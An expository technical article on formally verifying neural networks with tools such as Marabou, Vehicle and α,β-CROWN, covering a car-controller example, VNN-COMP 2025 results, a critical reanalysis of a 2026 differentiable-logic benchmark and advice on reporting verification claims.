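A guarantee about a larger system depends on a guarantee about the network inside it. After training, an engineer can check the network for a safety property in two ways. An attack such as PGD can only disprove the property, while a verifier such as Marabou can prove or disprove it unless it runs out of time.

### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

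A ReLU unit either passes its input on or returns zero. Once a verifier fixes which happens at every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods can solve. A verifier cannot try every combination, because an ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers instead calculate bounds that hold for many combinations at once, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

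The function ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) is at most 1.5 for every u between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic alone can't prove it. It puts each term between 0 and 1, so it shows only that the sum is at most 2. Splitting the range at u = 0 gives two cases that together prove the property. If u ≥ 0, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If u ≤ 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1.

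This is the branch-and-bound method that some certified training also uses. It can still take very long. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Marabou works mainly with linear constraints and splits on the ReLUs. Other verifiers are faster on larger networks but are not guaranteed to reach an answer. α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches by passing linear bounds through the network on a graphics card and then splitting where necessary.

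### The car's property as two queries

The car's property requires the predicted position s to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 for every pair of readings. Vehicle negates this and asks for a pair of readings at which s is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. It then turns the two sides of the "or" into separate Marabou queries. With a and b for the rescaled current and previous readings and v for the network's output, the June 2026 slides by Daggitt give them as:

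- Query 1: 16a − 8b + v ≤ 2.75
- Query 2: −16a + 8b − v ≤ −5.25

Both queries also limit a and b to between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The property holds if neither query has a solution.

Suppose the network behaves like the controller −1.5x + y from the training example. At readings of 3.25 and 0, the rescaled inputs are 0.90625 and 0.5, and the output is −4.875. The left side of Query 2 is then −14.5 + 4 + 4.875 = −5.625, which is below −5.25, so these inputs are a counterexample. Vehicle multiplies each input by 8 and subtracts 4 to recover the readings in metres. Anyone can check the counterexample without trusting Vehicle or Marabou by running the controller at those readings, which gives s = 1.625.

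One training step raised the controller's weight from 1.5 to 1.6625. After that step, s stays within 1.10 of zero, so 16a − 8b + v stays between 2.90 and 5.10 and neither query has a solution.

To write the queries, Vehicle has to remove every variable measured in metres, which it does by substituting equations into one another and combining inequalities. It turns a property with many "and"s and "or"s into a tree with a query at the end of each branch. Vehicle then saves the tree to disk, runs Marabou on the queries and records the answers.

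### From a stored answer to a proof about the car

Agda may recheck a proof several times a minute while somebody is editing it, which is too often to run Marabou each time. Vehicle therefore stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of every network and data file it used. When the exported Agda code calls Vehicle to confirm the property, Vehicle compares the hashes and looks up the stored answer. If an engineer retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new weights.

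The induction in Agda then extends the result to a drive of any length. Tools such as CORA can analyse a network and its surroundings together without a handwritten proof, but Daggitt and colleagues point out that these tools' guarantees usually cover a limited number of time steps, and that performance falls quickly as that number grows.

Agda still has to accept Marabou's answer without checking it. Marabou can record its proof in a certificate that a much simpler program can check. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the original checker is part of Marabou and uses rounded arithmetic, while a later one in Imandra uses exact arithmetic but is slower. In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues were still exploring how to pass such certificates to a proof assistant.

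### Limits on the property and on the arithmetic

Vehicle can verify only properties that Marabou can verify. It therefore rejects a limit on kinetic energy if the speed comes from the network, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. It also rejects alternating quantifiers, as in "for every wind speed there is a reading at which the controller steers left". Some recent verifiers accept polynomial constraints, but Vehicle's published case studies use Marabou.

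The proof is also about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. An actual network uses floating-point numbers, which have between 4 and 32 bits, and rounds every result. With 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds its signals.

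Cordeiro and colleagues cite two demonstrations that rounding matters. Jia and Rinard developed a search for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had proved. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that an analysis cannot detect if it ignores rounding. For the car, an engineer could prove a slightly narrower band, such as −1.24 to 1.24. That helps only if the margin is larger than the worst rounding error, which somebody has to calculate for the particular software and chip.

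### How large a network a verifier can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. When the ACAS Xu benchmark was new, some cases took days and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each.

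α,β-CROWN won the competition. On a selection of the benchmarks, its results were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
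| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it had only 18 cases, and in some of them only a single pixel could change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their cases remained open. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, had removed easy cases from them, so the figures are not verified rates for ordinary test images. For the sentence classifiers, the proofs cover a small network that receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, but not the language model that produces those numbers.

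Verifiers can also be wrong. One benchmark has 50 cases with counterexamples planted where PGD is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the test, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 others as proved, and CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. Rounding made such errors harder to judge, because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The false proofs earned points under the exact rule and were penalised under the tolerant one.

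A similar problem affected CIFAR-100. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two must have disagreed on at least 19. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Marabou was not among the tools ranked in 2025, so the table does not show what a Vehicle user can expect. The drug-dosing network that Marabou verified in the 2026 Vehicle study has roughly 9,000 weights. Vehicle users may gain access to other verifiers, since Daggitt lists the new version 2.0 of the competition's standard query format as Vehicle's output for verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again compared scalability and speed on standard formats and hardware.

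### The 2026 benchmark of differentiable logics

In the 2026 study that introduced QLL for training, Flinkow and colleagues attacked and verified networks trained with seven logics. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and 340 photographs of dice, of which 68 were reserved for testing. The classifiers were deliberately small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, so that Marabou could cope with them. The properties covered a box of size ε around each test image, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

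- Classification robustness (ε = 0.2): the correct label keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness (ε = 0.1): the correct label's score stays above a fixed threshold, 0.7 for MNIST and 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST.
- Clothing and footwear (ε = 0.1): if the image shows clothing, its correct label scores higher than every kind of footwear, and the reverse.
- Exactly one (ε = 4/255): of each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.
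- Not both (ε = 4/255): the network never reports two opposite faces together.

The baseline was ordinary training on the data, without a search or a logic. Flinkow and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds, which vary the starting weights, and averaged the results. The attack was AutoPGD, with 20 steps and 2 restarts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 30 steps and 3 restarts on the dice. For the proofs, they ran Marabou through Vehicle on a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The paper does not give the size of the subset, but nearly all the verified rates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 100 images in each of five runs. Verification took almost nine days of computing time, and training took less than four.

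The attack needs a number to maximise, and the study tried two. The "own attack" follows the loss of the logic used in training, while the "QLL attack" follows the QLL loss for every network. The results for classification robustness on MNIST, in per cent, were:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Attack pass rate, own attack | Attack pass rate, QLL attack | Verified rate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
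| Baseline | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

When each network is judged by its own attack, the four trained with fuzzy logics are the most robust in the table and the QLL network is the least robust, but the order is reversed when they are ranked by verified rate.

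### Why the attacks missed so many counterexamples

The Gödel network's attack pass rate fell from 94.7% to 0.3% when the search followed a different loss, so exposing its failures did not require a proof. The original search had missed counterexamples that were easy to find.

Flat regions in the loss are a large part of the reason. Suppose the correct label scores 0.8 and a rival label scores 0.3. In Gödel logic, the statement "the rival scores no higher than the correct label" has a truth value of 1 and a slope of zero, and DL2's loss is flat there too. In QLL, the statement's value is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which rises as the gap narrows, so a search that starts near a correctly classified image has a slope to follow.

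The same weakness damages training, because each network was trained on the points found by searching with its own logic. The Gödel network's training points therefore probably included few real violations. On the dice, the networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic for the "not both" property match the baseline's accuracy and verified rates to the last digit, including the standard deviations, so the logical loss apparently never changed their weights. For Gödel logic, the likely cause is its "not" operator, which is flat everywhere except at zero.

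STL keeps a slope after a property is satisfied, yet its pass rate on MNIST also dropped from 68.5% to 8.2% under the QLL attack, so vanishing slopes do not explain every such drop. A search can also fail because it follows a slope in an unhelpful direction, stops at a local peak, or runs out of steps.

These results don't show how much of QLL's advantage comes from its loss and how much from its search. Training every network on points found by the QLL search, while keeping each network's own logic for the loss, would separate the two effects. If DL2 then came close to QLL, an engineer could keep DL2 and replace only the search.

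### How far QLL's lead can be trusted

Marabou left some cases unfinished, so the verified rate is a lower limit. If the verified images are typical of the test set, the share of MNIST images for which the property holds is between 46.0% and 67.7% for QLL and between 10.4% and 23.1% for DL2. The ranges do not overlap, so QLL's average would still be higher than DL2's however the unfinished cases turned out.

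Verified rates varied widely between runs, however, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2's standard deviation is twice its average rate, so a single run probably produced most of its proofs. On Fashion-MNIST, QLL reached 23.2% for the same property, while the baseline, DL2 and STL all stayed at zero.

The table omits the fuzzy logics for the other properties. STL's parameter ν is 5 throughout, and QLL's parameter p is 5 except where stated.

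| Property | Training | Prediction accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Verified rate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | Baseline | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |
| Strong robustness, MNIST | Baseline | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
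| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Strong robustness, Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 87.4 | – | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| | DL2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| | STL | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| | QLL | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Dice: exactly one | Baseline | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
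| | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | STL | 82.9 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Dice: not both | Baseline | 83.8 | – | 56.5 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| | STL | 83.8 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 |
| | QLL | 82.9 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 |

The clothing and footwear result is the strongest evidence for QLL. Flinkow and colleagues give QLL's verified rate as 97.4% in their introduction and 87.2% in their main table. Their appendix shows that the higher figure comes from p = 1 and the lower one from p = 5. The rates at p = 2 and p = 10 were 90.4% and 88.0%. The 97.4% figure slightly overstates QLL's performance because it is the best of four settings, but even the worst is far above DL2's 31.0%, and above the 61.8% that DL2 could reach if every case that survived the QLL attack were safe. The gap was much smaller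 in boxes half as wide, where DL2's verified rate was 85.6% and QLL's was 99.8%.

On strong robustness, STL and QLL are tied to the last digit. This property is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", and both logics translate a comparison as the same subtraction, so the two runs were in effect the same experiment. The high verified rates also mean less than they seem to, because a threshold on the raw score does not keep the label stable. (For Fashion-MNIST, the paper's list of settings gives a box size of 0.2, while the results are headed 0.1.)

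The dice results are much weaker. For "exactly one", the verified rates of 14.7% for QLL and 10.6% for STL have standard deviations of about 10 points. If Marabou checked all 68 test images in each of five runs, these rates equal 50 proofs for QLL and 36 for STL, out of 340. DL2 (3.2%) and all four fuzzy logics have lower verified rates than the baseline (6.2%), but results vary too much between runs to conclude that the logics did harm. Some of the fuzzy results may also come from fewer than five runs. Gödel logic's pass rate of 24.5% under the QLL attack matches 50 out of 204 images, or three runs, but no whole number of images out of 340.

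For "not both", STL and QLL each led at two of the four parameter values. The paper's claim that QLL consistently beats every other logic is therefore too strong. QLL clearly won on classification robustness and on clothing and footwear, tied with STL on strong robustness, and had no reliable lead over STL on the dice.

The baseline could also have been fairer, because the ordinary networks were never trained on attacked images. Beating them therefore does not show that a logic was needed. The benchmark omits the obvious alternatives for classification robustness, standard adversarial training and certified training. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations that do not reflect real applications.

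### Verifying, retraining and verifying again

Engineers rarely get a proof on the first attempt, so they usually train the network towards the specification, try to verify it, and retrain and verify it again if the proof fails. This procedure is known as continuous verification.

Running an attack before every proof makes sense, because an attack needs less computation and sometimes finds a counterexample when the verifier does not. For the QLL networks on MNIST, Marabou found counterexamples in 24.0% of its cases within the time limit, while the attack found them for 32.2% of the test images. Some of the cases Marabou left undecided were probably violations that the attack had already found. Vehicle users need a separate tool for the attack, since in June 2026 Daggitt listed gradient-based counterexample search as "soon to be implemented".

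The next step depends on the verifier's result. A counterexample may reveal a mistake in the specification, such as a limit in the wrong units, so the engineer should check it before training on it. If the counterexample is genuine, the engineer can add it to the training data, strengthen the search or raise the logical weight. If the verifier ran out of time, more training may not be the right response. Allowing more time, dividing the region into smaller boxes or choosing a smaller network may produce a proof of a property that already holds.

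The cycle of checking and retraining may go on indefinitely, because each retraining invalidates all earlier proofs and can create new violations.

If the engineer checks robustness around a set of test images and keeps retraining on counterexamples found near them, the verified rate on those images will overstate the network's robustness around others. The final check therefore needs images that were not used in this retraining. The car's property avoids this problem because its single region already contains every pair of readings the controller can receive.

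### What to report

The QLL benchmark is unusually open about its results, and most of the criticisms above were possible only because its appendix gives both attacks, the unknown cases and the spread between runs. Anyone judging a claim that a network satisfies a property needs the following:

- The exact property, with the input region, its units and any rescaling, and an identifier such as a hash for the network that was checked.
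- The number of cases proved, refuted and left unknown, how they were chosen, and the time limit. For QLL on MNIST, "46% proved, 24% refuted, 30% unknown" is much more informative than 46% alone.
- The loss, number of steps and number of restarts in the attack, and the result of at least one attack that training did not use.
- Prediction accuracy for the same network.
- The results of every run and every parameter setting, and whether the settings were chosen on the test images.
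- The verifier and its version, whether a separate program checked the proof, and the number format and hardware on which the network will actually run.
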